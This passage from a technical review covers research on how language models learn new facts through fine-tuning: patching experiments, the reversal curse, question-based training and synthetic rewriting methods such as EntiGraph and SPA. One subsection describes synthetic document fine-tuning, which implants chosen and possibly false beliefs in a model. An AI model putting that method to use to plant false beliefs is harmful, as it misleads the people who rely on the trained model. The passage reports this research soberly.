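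Other checks make it unlikely that the gains are only luck. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5 7B had memorized the facts but never learned to chain them, patching the starting entity (here "embryo") scored 0.64, compared with 0.14 for a random position and 0.20 for the words describing either relation. Dai and colleagues also patched the entity's state from the simple question the model had trained on into the chained question. Largely the same pairs of layers worked, with a correlation of 0.80, so the useful state already forms when the model answers the simple question.

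Moving a state from an early or late layer into the middle of the network worked best. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores facts in layers that suit direct recall, while chaining happens in the middle layers. Of the runs that eventually learned to chain, 73% with Llama 3.1 8B and 63% with Qwen2.5 7B already had some move between layers that gave a fully correct answer at the moment of memorization. Without such a move, the models could answer at that point in only 12% and 5% of these runs. In the runs that failed, useful states also appeared but never spread far enough. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the saturated loss, which by then does little to change the model.

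A patch is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the computation. It can show that a state placed in a certain layer is enough to produce the right answer, but not that the model normally fails because that layer lacks the state. The patch may also work by removing something that was causing the wrong answer.

### A training method based on the finding

If the explanation is right, training the middle layers to carry what the late layers contain should help without any patching. Dai and colleagues added a term for this to the loss:

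loss = answer loss + λ × |middle state − late state|² / |late state|²

Both states belong to the entity in the question, one halfway through the network and the other three-quarters of the way through. The method holds the later state fixed, so the extra term changes only the middle state, and λ sets the term's weight. The models still trained only on single facts, not on chained questions.

With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3B version. Llama 3.2 gained less, from 8.9% to 10.6% at 1B and from 13.2% to 15.7% at 3B. Recall of the single facts stayed at about 98%. Dai and colleagues did not try the method on their 7B and 8B models.

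These gains are much smaller than the patched scores, but they are better evidence because they don't depend on hindsight about individual questions. Applying the term to the words before the entity instead gave no improvement, as the explanation predicts.

In the pilot runs, pulling layer 11 of the 3B model towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%. If the main problem were that facts sit too late in the network, the direction should matter. The scores may be similar because early layers also held useful states, but making layers more alike might help for some other reason. For users, written reasoning currently works better, raising the untreated 3B model's score to 28.8%.

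### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse partly to inconsistency, their term for a mismatch between a model's representations of a person as input and as output. The input representation forms in the lower layers, when the model reads the name, and the output representation forms in the upper layers, when it is about to write the name. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" therefore changes Mary Stone's output representation, while a question that begins with her name uses her input representation.

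Their name for the other proposed cause, interference between similar names, is entanglement. Suppose a feed-forward layer turns names into representations. Two similar names activate some of the same keys, so they share some of the same values. If α and β are the activations for persons a and b, a training step of size η on a also moves b:

change in a = −η (α · α) × gradient for a

change in b = −η (α · β) × gradient for a

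For instance, suppose a's name activates keys 1 and 2 and b's name activates keys 2 and 3, all with strength 1. Then α · α is 2 and α · β is 1, so person b moves half as far as a, although the training text did not mention b.

Wang and Sun tested both ideas with their redesigned model, which predicts representations instead of tokens and can reverse facts. Deeper versions did worse, as expected if interference builds up from layer to layer. When 20 entities shared each part of a name, the deeper versions' performance fell to near zero.

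Making the layers wider helped only a little. Replacing the last name-reading layer with a memory layer, which gives each name nearly its own set of values, helped much more. It did so even when compared with a wide model that had about the same number of parameters. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary transformer had no effect, so Wang and Sun regard inconsistency as the main obstacle.

These tests show that consistent and separate representations are enough for reversal in this artificial setting. Wang and Sun did not compare the two representations of an entity inside a trained language model, so the tests don't establish that inconsistency causes the failure in Llama or GPT. The memory layer also relies on a one-to-one match between names and entities, which real text often lacks.

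### A structure that works in both directions

An ordinary transformer can sometimes reverse facts about people with ordinary names. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 12-layer models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the text didn't state who anyone's father or mother was, but the model could infer this from statements of who each person's sons and daughters were.

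All 27 models learned the training text perfectly. The models with little weight decay failed on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some models reached nearly 100% on them and others still failed, depending on the random seed.

Kim and colleagues then probed the states for a structure that would support both directions. Their probe scores a subject s and an object o for each relation with a matrix M:

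score = sᵀ M o

Swapping the rows and columns of M gives the score for the inverse relation, so one matrix can score both "husband" and "wife". This probe was more than 95% accurate in the middle layers of a model that had learned to reverse relations, but in a model that had not, its accuracy was often close to the one-third expected from guessing within the right family. The swapped matrix for "husband" also worked as a probe for "wife".

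After an edit changed who someone's husband was, models with this structure usually updated the wife and children as well. Across models, the probe's accuracy explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread. This is a correlation, and weight decay could have produced both the probe's accuracy and the spread of edits.

Wang and Sun's ordinary transformers never reversed a fact when entities had two-token names. The names may explain why this result differs from Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues gave everyone in a family the same middle and last name, so a child's name contains most of the parent's. Wang and Sun paired entities at random, so the model couldn't use a shared name to infer which entities were paired. A company's documents are usually more like Wang and Sun's data.

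### Where the explanations agree and compete

In all of these accounts, a model can have information somewhere in its weights but not where it can use it to answer a question. For questions in the trained order, the biography probes and self-patching point to different failures. In the fixed-order biographies, the state at the name seems to contain no employer, so patching would have nothing to move. In Dai and colleagues' models, the useful state exists but the middle layers don't receive it. Both findings can be right, because Dai and colleagues trained on short questions that start from an entity, which already forces the model to attach each fact to that entity.

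The explanations for the reversal curse compete more directly. If the problem is that a feed-forward layer lacks an entry for B, the remedy is to add one, and Guo and colleagues' reverse edits worked without changing how the model represents entities. If Wang and Sun are right, a model with one consistent representation of B could learn to infer reverse facts without a separate entry for each. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a transformer can learn such a structure but often doesn't under ordinary training.

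Self-patching could help decide between the two explanations. If moving B's state from the layers that predict it to the layers that read it recovered A, the link would exist and only the representations would differ. If no move helped, a missing entry would be more likely. Dai and colleagues tested only chained and shared-answer questions, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

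## Remedies that train on questions as well as documents

If a model stores facts in a form it can't retrieve when asked about them, one remedy is to train it on questions before the new documents, which Jiang and colleagues call pre-instruction-tuning. Models are usually trained on the documents first, so they have already stored the facts in some form by the time they train on questions. The hope is that a model that first learns how people ask for facts will store new ones in a form it can use to answer questions.

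The questions don't have to be about the new documents. In the Wiki2023 experiments, the model trains on questions about the 1,720 practice articles but never on questions about the 256 test articles.

### The training sequences

The table shows what the model trained on in each phase. A plus sign means that it trained on the materials together.

| Method | First phase | Second phase | Third phase | Exact match, Llama-2 7B | Exact match, Llama-2 70B |
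|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Test articles | – | – | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Standard order | Practice articles + test articles | Practice questions | – | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed | Practice questions + practice articles + test articles | – | – | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions only, then test articles | Practice questions | Test articles | – | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Pre-instruction-tuning | Practice questions + practice articles | Test articles | – | 45.4% | 62.7% |
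| Improved version | Practice questions | Practice questions + practice articles | Test articles | 48.1% | – |

The improved version beat the standard order by 17.8 points on the 7B model, the only size for which Jiang and colleagues report it. The model still scored 24 points below its open-book score of 72.2%. Without the improved version, the 70B model came within 16 points of its open-book score.

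Mixing all the articles and questions together resembles how Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies and questions. It clearly helps Llama-2 too, though less than training on the test articles last.

The model has to keep training on the practice questions while it trains on the practice articles. When it trained on the questions first and then on the articles alone, its accuracy on the practice questions fell from nearly perfect to 30%. Trained this way, the 7B model scored only 32.5% on the test questions, and the 70B model scored 54.6%.

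### Why the order matters

Several simpler explanations do not account for the gain from pre-instruction-tuning. The 7B model scored 26.9% when it was trained on the practice articles and then the test articles, without any questions, so more text about films is not enough. Practice questions alone did little for the 7B model, although they raised the 70B model's score by eight points. Giving answer tokens extra weight in the loss hardly helped, so the gain does not come just from putting more weight on important words.

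The best evidence comes from runs that differed only in the order of the training material. Jiang and colleagues presented every practice article and its questions three times. In one pair of runs, they put all three repeats of the questions either before or after those of the article. The 7B model scored 38.2% with the questions first. With the article first it scored 27.2%, no better than when it skipped the practice phase.

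In another arrangement, the model went through the whole practice set three times and scored 45.9% with questions first and 43.2% with articles first. The gap is smaller, probably because from the second pass on, the model has already seen an article's questions when it rereads the article.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn how questions access facts before it learns to store facts from documents. They did not examine the models' internal states, so the reason this order helps is a guess, but it may change which words a model uses to predict a fact. A model that has already learned from a question that Jennifer Lame edited *Oppenheimer* can use the film's title to predict her name in the article. A model that reads the article first can instead predict her name from the few words before it. After many practice articles, the model trained on questions first might also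 use titles to predict facts in new articles.

Increasing the passes through the practice material from one to three raised the score from 33.3% to 45.4%, but ten passes raised it only to 46.5%. A further round of practice questions after the mixed phase did not help.

### Transfer to other subjects and questions

To test whether practice on films prepares a model only for other films, Jiang and colleagues replaced the practice material on films with 2023 Wikipedia articles on other subjects, such as economics and politics. Pre-instruction-tuning scored 36.9% on the film questions with the 7B model, against 23.6% for the standard order, and 55.2% against 42.8% with the 70B model. These gains of 12 to 13 points are only slightly smaller than the 15 to 16 points from practice on films.

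They also trained the 7B model on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies after practice on those other subjects. It answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.6% after continued pre-training alone. On the 93 questions people asked on Google, pre-instruction-tuning scored 29.0% and the standard order 21.5%. The difference is only seven questions, so it is weak evidence.

None of this shows that pre-instruction-tuning helps with the reversal curse, because the test questions give the name of the film or person and ask for a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on reverse questions about some people did not help models answer such questions about other people, so there is little reason to expect a benefit.

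### A second test, and a successor

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Tuning*, tested pre-instruction-tuning on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles from September and October 2023. (The 2025 study of mixed training on biographies is by a different group, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues.) They also proposed a successor, Self-Tuning, with three phases:

1. The model trains on practice articles, their questions and a set of exercises. A program makes the exercises from each article, for example by blanking out a name, asking whether a statement follows from the text, or asking for the whole article given only its title.
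2. The model trains on the test articles while reviewing the practice questions.
3. The model trains on the test articles again, with only a small sample of practice questions to preserve the format.

As in pre-instruction-tuning, none of the questions or exercises are about the test articles. The practice articles were biographies in all the runs below, including the runs tested on films.

| Llama-2 7B | Biographies, exact match | Biographies, share of answer words in the reply | Perplexity on the test biographies | Films, exact match |
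|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard order | 5.1% | 19.1% | 6.83 | 3.8% |
| Pre-instruction-tuning | 11.6% | 28.9% | 2.08 | 4.5% |
| Improved version | 20.1% | 37.6% | 1.78 | – |
| Everything mixed | 20.7% | 40.0% | 1.42 | – |
| Self-Tuning | 31.5% | 52.6% | 1.11 | 16.4% |
| Open-book, before training | 31.8% | 75.6% | – | 34.5% |

These results are less favorable to pre-instruction-tuning. It still beat the standard order on biographies, but mixing everything worked better. On films, it barely beat the standard order.

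However, the models had trained on the test articles for only three epochs at a low learning rate, and most had not finished memorizing the text. Jiang and colleagues trained their 7B model for ten epochs at a higher rate. The methods with the lowest perplexity on the biographies also scored highest, so the ranking partly reflects how fast the model learned. But Self-Tuning stayed ahead of pre-instruction-tuning in runs of up to 50 epochs, so speed does not fully explain its lead.

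Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Tuning as comparable to the open-book setting. Their exact-match scores are comparable, but the open-book model gave far more of the correct words. It probably lost exact-match points because its replies were longer.

They also tested other models on new biographies. Mistral 7B scored 13.9% with the standard order, 23.1% with pre-instruction-tuning and 36.5% with Self-Tuning. Qwen2 7B scored 9.4%, 9.5% and 28.5%. The benefit of pre-instruction-tuning thus depends heavily on the model and the training settings, while the added exercises raised scores every time.

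### The same facts in four training tasks

Questions might work well simply because they are short and clear. To test this, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, fine-tuned four sets of models on the same 126 facts about events of 2024, using a different task for each set. The tasks were answering questions, filling in blanks, translating the facts from French into English, and converting them into JSON, a structured data format. The test questions shared no words with the training questions except essential names.

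Models trained on questions answered an average of 48% of the test questions correctly, compared with 32% for blanks, 20% for JSON and 17% for translation. The paper's abstract gives the 48% figure for questions and blanks together, but the body gives it for questions alone. The five models in the paper's main comparison average 53% when trained on questions. Larger models did better. Qwen2.5 trained on questions scored 38% at 1.5 billion parameters and 72% at 72 billion.

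Jan and colleagues argue that questions and fill-in-the-blank exercises require comprehension, whereas the other tasks only map one string to another. A simpler explanation is that the prompt for translation or JSON already contains the whole fact, so the model can copy it without storing it. Questions and blanks leave the answer out, so the model has to produce it from its weights. The later sentences of a document are probably hard to learn for the same reason.

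### Writing questions about the new documents

Pre-instruction-tuning needs practice documents paired with questions. Many later methods instead have a language model write questions about the new documents, then train on the questions and answers. *New News* (2025) had Qwen2.5 models write their own training text about invented news. Questions and answers worked much better than paraphrases or lists of implications. In mathematics and coding, the larger models did almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt.

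Training on enough generated text can nearly eliminate the perplexity curse on short passages. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 120 million tokens of text generated from 200 Wikipedia passages, about 4,000 times the length of the originals. Training on generated questions and answers raised closed-book accuracy from 31.3% to 89.6%, close to the open-book score of 91.4%. Plain rephrasing reached 86.9%, so most of the gain came from the amount and variety of text, not the question format.

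On longer documents, training on questions did less well. Llama 3 8B scored 52.3% on multiple-choice questions after training on generated questions, and 56.2% after training on text about how the entities in each document relate. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the relational text, while a weaker model wrote the questions. In a smaller run, having the weaker model write the questions instead of GPT-4 Turbo lowered the score for question training from 53.0% to 47.5%, so the choice of writer could account for the whole difference between the two methods.

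Questions can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning instead of serving as training text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B writes out the implications of a passage, and a copy of the model trains on them. Reinforcement learning then favors the implications that let the copy answer the most questions about the passage. After training on a single passage alone, the copy answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Adding implications written before reinforcement learning raised this to 39.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%. Each attempt at writing implications takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. Tang and colleagues found that the method levels off as the amount of text grows, because its output becomes repetitive. It reached 74.2% at 120 million tokens.

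The form of the answers may also matter. Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, trained a LoRA adapter for a small Gemma 4 model on 15 documents, with eight questions for each claim and two more held out for testing. At first the adapter answered 55.6% of the held-out questions correctly. After he shortened the answers to between one and six words and removed trivia and duplicates, it answered 84.2% correctly. Part of the gain may come from an easier test, because short answers are easier to reproduce and the number of held-out questions varied between runs.

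The original model scored lower than the adapter, at 65.6%, even when its prompt included the right passage. Figuerola Hurtado warns that the scoring favored the adapter because its answers had the same style as the reference answers. He also ran each experiment only once.

Generated questions can miss part of a document. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, had Qwen3 models write thousands of questions and other exercises about three document collections. About 6% to 25% of the text was never used to support an answer, and later questions kept returning to the same passages. Layout also affected which passages the models asked about. Adding a banner that called a paragraph the most important one raised the share of questions about it from 25.2% to 36.3%. Assigning a particular sentence to each question reduced the bias.

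Question writers can also cover the reverse direction if someone asks them to. The instructions in *Doc-to-LoRA* tell the model to consider reversal questions.

### The risk of teaching the test

Models trained on questions through pre-instruction-tuning or Self-Tuning could have learned what kinds of facts the test tends to cover. The same kind of question writer produced both the practice and test questions, and questions about films are often about who directed or edited them. But the models can't have memorized the test answers from the practice questions, because none of those questions were about the test articles.

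The gains on other subjects and on biographies suggest that pre-instruction-tuning also teaches something more general. But Zhang and colleagues, who used only biographies for practice, found almost no gain when they moved to films. Jiang and colleagues used practice articles from many subjects, so this transfer may need more varied practice or more training.

The objection is stronger when the training questions concern the test documents. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2 7B on 117 news articles and various rewritings of them. When GPT-4o wrote the training text, question-and-answer versions worked better than other rewritings, but GPT-4o had also written the test questions. When Llama-2 wrote its own training text, question-and-answer versions and other rewritings worked equally well. Abonizio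 and colleagues made sure no training question appeared in the test, but similar questions could still have given GPT-4o's question-and-answer text an advantage.

Training on likely questions is a reasonable approach for a company that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions, but it works less well for questions nobody anticipated. Jan and colleagues asked people to write questions that require applying a fact rather than stating it. The models trained on direct questions answered 21% to 30% of these correctly, compared with 45% to 61% of the direct ones.

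## Remedies that rewrite a small corpus into a larger one

Writing questions about a document helps most when people later ask similar ones. Another remedy, which doesn't require guessing the questions, is to rewrite the document many times, giving a small corpus the kind of variety the web already has for well-known subjects. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write the varied texts, then continue pre-training another model on them.

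Rewording and shuffling also worked for invented biographies, but those were only six sentences long each. Expanding a real article requires a method that still produces different text after thousands of requests.

### Writing about pairs of entities

Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, gets this variety from combinations of the things a document mentions:

1. A model reads a document and lists its important people, places, concepts and other entities.
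2. The model reads the document again, together with two or three entities from the list, and writes about how they relate in that document.
3. It repeats the second step for every pair of entities and for many of the triples.
4. The model that is to learn the documents trains on all of this text with the ordinary next-token loss.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the writer rarely gets the same request twice. The method also addresses one likely cause of the perplexity curse, because a text about how Jennifer Lame relates to *Oppenheimer* would have to name both her and the film, which the sentence about editing in the film's article does not do.

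### The test on QuALITY articles

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand these from about 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result for two epochs. About a tenth of the training batches came from general web text, to limit forgetting.

The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The researchers added the article's title and author to every question so that the question would make sense without the text. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer.

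Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% before training on the EntiGraph text and 56.2% after. Training on the original articles instead lowered its accuracy below 39.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on such a narrow range of text harmed the model's general English, and that the articles varied too little in how they presented their facts for the model to learn them. Their best setting for the original articles was only four passes at a low learning rate, which probably left the text far from memorized, so this failure is not clear evidence of the perplexity curse.

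Paraphrases worked less well than EntiGraph. The researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens because accuracy was already clearly lower than with EntiGraph and was rising more slowly.

With EntiGraph, each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about the same number of points, up to the full 455 million tokens.

The model could also apply what it had learned to other tasks. After instruction-tuning, it summarized articles given only their titles and authors. When prompted for longer summaries, it added more of the important claims and only a few more false ones, whereas a model trained on the original articles added mostly false claims.

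### How rearranging a text can add knowledge

EntiGraph is not supposed to add any facts to the source, so the reason it should help is not obvious. Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which knowledge consists of links from one entity to another. They assume that each possible link appears in the source with probability p, and that a language model learns every link in its training text and infers no others.

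Each round of generation picks two entities, x and y, at random and looks for the shortest chain of source links from x to y. If a chain exists, the new text links x directly to every entity along it, including y. Otherwise, the round adds nothing.

Suppose the source links A to B, B to C and C to D. Four entities have 12 possible links, since direction matters, so the model starts with 3, or 25%. A round that picks A and D adds the links from A to C and from A to D. The link from B to D is added only in a round that picks B and D.

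If each round has probability q of producing a link, then the chance that the link has appeared after t rounds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

Here q is 2/12 for the link from A to C, which two different picks produce, and 1/12 for each of the other two missing links. The expected accuracy is therefore

1/4 + (1/12) × [(1 − (5/6)ᵗ) + 2 × (1 − (11/12)ᵗ)]

which gives 41.7% after ten rounds and 46.9% after 20. It can never pass 50%, because no chain leads backwards from D to A. For a large set of entities, the formula becomes

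accuracy after t rounds ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) (1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

where C depends on how many pairs a chain connects, aₖ is the chance per round of adding a link of type k, and μ(k) is the share of links of that type. Accuracy first rises quickly, then slows to roughly logarithmic growth as only the rarer links remain, and finally levels off.

This formula closely fits the QuALITY results, but that is modest support because the formula has several adjustable parameters and the curve is smooth. The model also ignores wording, so it predicts that paraphrases have no effect, since they add no links. In the previous section's experiment on Wikipedia passages, however, paraphrases alone brought accuracy close to the open-book score.

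The simplified model leaves out backward links, but a real writer can mention either of two entities first, so EntiGraph might also ease the reversal curse. The QuALITY test can't confirm this because it doesn't separate forward from reverse questions.

### What the stronger writer contributes

GPT-4 Turbo is much more capable than Llama 3 8B, so some of the gain could come from GPT-4's own knowledge. That knowledge can't account for all of the gain, because GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the articles, less than the 8B model scored after training. But GPT-4 had each article in its prompt as it wrote, and it may have added inferences that a smaller model would miss.

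Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reports a better control. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, about as capable as the model being trained, replaced GPT-4 Turbo and generated 334 million tokens. Accuracy rose at the same rate per doubling as before and ended above GPT-4 Turbo's closed-book score, but it was always lower than with GPT-4 Turbo's text. Paraphrases generated by Llama improved accuracy at a different rate. The steady growth thus seems to come from the method, while a stronger generating model adds a fixed amount of accuracy.

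The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 made things up by labeling 150 random sentences from its text. About 53% were subjective, such as interpretations of a character, and the source supported 94.4% of the rest. Yang warns that the articles are fairly simple and that a model might make more mistakes with a complex research paper.

In both the EntiGraph text and the paraphrases, fewer than 1% of eight-token sequences also appeared in the source, so EntiGraph's advantage doesn't come from copying less. It may come from less repetition within the generated text, which this check didn't measure.

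On a second corpus, 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, EntiGraph raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.3% to 53.9%. The gain is smaller, but the transcripts contain only 124,000 tokens, and the questions are harder and can have several right answers.

### Letting the model decide how to study

EntiGraph always uses the same kind of request, whereas *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose how to study each document. The model first reads the document and proposes strategies, such as writing a timeline for a historical period or an analogy for a concept. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the results become training text. In one version, the prompt also describes the kind of test to come, and the model writes some possible questions before it proposes strategies.

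They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words from each method. One test used 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and another used the financial filings of public companies. GPT-4o judged Llama's answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia questions | Filings, look-up questions | Filings, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
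| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, with the kind of test described | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| Document in the prompt, no training | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading matched the open-book score. That score is low for an open-book test, probably because it came from a base model that had not been trained to answer questions. A 70B chat model with the same documents in its prompt scored 90.6%. The Wikipedia articles were already in the pre-training data, so this test covers facts the model had been trained on before but had learned poorly.

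Lin and colleagues tested whether Active Reading works better simply because its text contains more of the answers. For 100 of the questions, they checked which methods' text contained the answer. All the methods soon covered most answers, and generated questions covered the most, even though they scored lower than Active Reading. Active Reading's texts about the same document overlapped less with one another, so the researchers attribute its success to variety.

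The 8B model scored higher after training on text it had generated itself (66.3%) than on text from a stronger 70B model (62.3%). The 70B model did better with the 70B text (77.1%) than with the 8B text (71.5%). Models may learn best from text close to what they already understand. But the 70B results need caution, because the paper lists a score of 75.8% for the 70B model before training, which is hard to believe on a closed-book test where the untrained 8B model scored 7.4%.

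When Lin and colleagues expanded the training set to 16 times as many articles, still less than 2% of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. The model gave plausible but wrong answers, such as naming an award's winner from a different year. Using a learning rate 30 times higher and mixing in a large share of ordinary pre-training data restored the lost accuracy. They don't know why the unrelated data helps.

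With these settings, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. On two sets of more common questions, the 8-billion-parameter model gained only two to four points.

### Training the writer

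Reinforcement learning can also be used to find good rewritings. SEAL, the method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* described in the previous section, rewards a model for writing implications that teach a passage's facts to a copy of itself. After this training, the model's text taught a passage's facts better than text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

The advantage is greatest when there is little text. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy on 200 passages rose from 58.2% with five generated texts per passage, as in the original experiment, to 70.7% with 27. Going from 27 texts to thousands added less than four percentage points.

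Tang and colleagues measured how repetitive the output had become by compressing it, since repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. SEAL's text shrank by a factor of 19, paraphrases by about 5 and Active Reading's text by about 4. Rewarding a model for whatever works best on one passage seems to make its writing less varied, which matters little for five texts but a lot for thousands.

### Seven fixed prompts

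In 2026, Tang and colleagues asked whether any of this machinery is necessary. Their own method, SPA, uses seven fixed prompts and nothing else. Each prompt produces the same amount of text about every document:

- explanations of the key concepts
- a mind map of how the concepts relate
- a list of implications
- questions and answers that call for analysis instead of recall
- a case study
- a discussion between two readers
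- an explanation in the style of a teacher

SPA was compared with other methods on the 200 Wikipedia passages, QuALITY and MultiHop-RAG, which has 609 articles and questions that combine facts from several of them. Within each column of the table, every method used the same number of training tokens.

| Closed-book accuracy | Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5 7B | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5 7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B |
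|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 120 million | 455 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| Before training | 31.3% | 39.3% | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% | – | – |
| SEAL | 74.2% | – | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% | 86.6% | 88.4% |

SPA came first in every column, but some of the margins are tiny. On the Wikipedia passages, it beat Active Reading by about ten questions out of 974. The EntiGraph score on QuALITY comes from the original paper, which used GPT-4 Turbo to generate the text. SPA used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that costs about a fiftieth as much. In a smaller QuALITY run, generating SPA's text with GPT-4o instead raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.5%, so SPA also benefits from a stronger generating model.

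The comparison with Active Reading on QuALITY is fairer, since both methods used the same model to write the training text. For five articles, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the output of each strategy. Some of the study strategies that a model had proposed for Active Reading worked well, but many barely helped, and some left the trained model worse than before training.

The model started at 31.3% accuracy on the Wikipedia passages. With 22 million tokens generated from a single prompt, accuracy rose to between 79.0% (key concepts) and 85.5% (implications). With the same amount of text from all seven prompts together, it rose to 87.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a large amount of rewritten text of almost any kind, and mixing the kinds added a few points.

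The best mixture is hard to identify. Implications and questions alone scored 88.2%, slightly above the full set, but they did slightly worse than the full set on QuALITY. On the first test, adding the discussions lowered the score to 85.0%, and adding the teacher's explanations as well raised it to 87.7%. These uneven changes suggest that differences of one or two points between methods may be due to chance.

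Variety doesn't fully explain the ranking either. Questions and answers taught the model the Wikipedia passages better than paraphrases did, even though they were more repetitive by the compression measure. Questions train the model to produce the answer from a short prompt, which may make up for the repetition.

### Implanting a chosen belief

These methods don't require the facts to be true. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, use the same approach to give a model a chosen belief. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they have a language model write many documents that treat a claim as true, then train another model on them.

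Training on synthetic documents can change a model's beliefs even when the model can recognize the documents as artificial. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), which tests how deeply models hold beliefs implanted this way, a Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning saying so. Training on them still changed its beliefs, and it then rated documents on the implanted topic as more realistic than before.

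Revising the documents several times to make them more realistic had little effect on the original model's ratings, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised versions as more likely to be artificial.

The format of the training data mattered more. Of the variations in the study, only training in a chat format always prevented the model from treating the false facts as true. This may be because explicit instructions put the model into a role in which it can repeat false information without treating it as true.

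When someone expands a company's documents, a model's ability to spot generated text therefore offers little protection against the writer's mistakes. If the writer repeats an error across many documents, the model will probably learn it as it would a fact.

### The cost of each fact

Yang and colleagues' main training run took about 41 hours on eight H100 processors and raised the number of correct answers by about 770. Each additional correct answer therefore took roughly 590,000 generated tokens and 25 minutes on one processor. The figures per fact are lower, because the articles contain many facts that the questions don't cover.

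The number of tokens needed for each additional correct answer rises steeply towards the end. In Tang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia passages, the first 22 million tokens produced about 550 additional correct answers, or one for every 40,000 tokens. The next 98 million produced about 35 more, or one for every 2.8 million.

Generating the text also costs money. In 2024, Yang and colleagues paid over $5,000 for 28 million tokens of questions and answers from GPT-4 Turbo, because each short batch of questions required a whole article as input. EntiGraph's longer outputs made each token much cheaper, and models such as gpt-oss-120b have since lowered the price further.

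Retrieval avoids nearly all of this. Yang and colleagues' retrieval system added at most 16 passages of about 1,000 characters to each question, or roughly 4,000 tokens. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it. By that measure, retrieval would use less computation than training for the first 700,000 or so questions, even without counting the computation needed to generate the training text. When a document changes, retrieval also needs only a new entry in the search index, whereas a trained model needs new text and more training.

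Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval needs a search index, more memory and more time per question. It can also fail on indirect questions that don't resemble the passage with the answer. Retrieval can be combined with training on the larger corpus. On QuALITY, Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% with retrieval alone and 62.6% with retrieval and EntiGraph training.

### Where a gap to open-book accuracy remains

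The best closed-book scores now match open-book ones on some tests but not on others. In the table, the open-book model is always the same model without the extra training. Its prompt contains retrieved passages for QuALITY and the relevant document for the other tests.

| Test | Training method | Closed-book, after training | Open-book, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | SPA | 91.3% | 91.4% |
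| Obscure Wikipedia questions | Active Reading | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| QuALITY | SPA | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Financial filings, look-up questions | Active Reading | 66.2% | 84.7% |
| Financial filings, all questions | Active Reading | 26.8% | 44.4% |

The gap has closed for short passages with simple questions, where Tang and colleagues generated about 4,000 times as much text as the source contained. For QuALITY, they generated only about 350 times as much, and the questions require more understanding. Because these differences occur together, it is unclear which matters more.

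The gap on QuALITY is also small partly because Llama 3 8B is weak at answering questions about the text it is given. The retrieval system found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but the model answered four in ten incorrectly. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the article in its prompt. A company that uses retrieval can get that improvement by switching to a better model, but one that has trained an 8B model on its documents would have to repeat the training.

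The gap was largest on the financial filings, where the trained model was more than 18 points behind even on look-up questions. Both models did much worse on the full set, which includes many questions that require calculation or reasoning as well as the right figures.

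## Remedies that change what the model predicts

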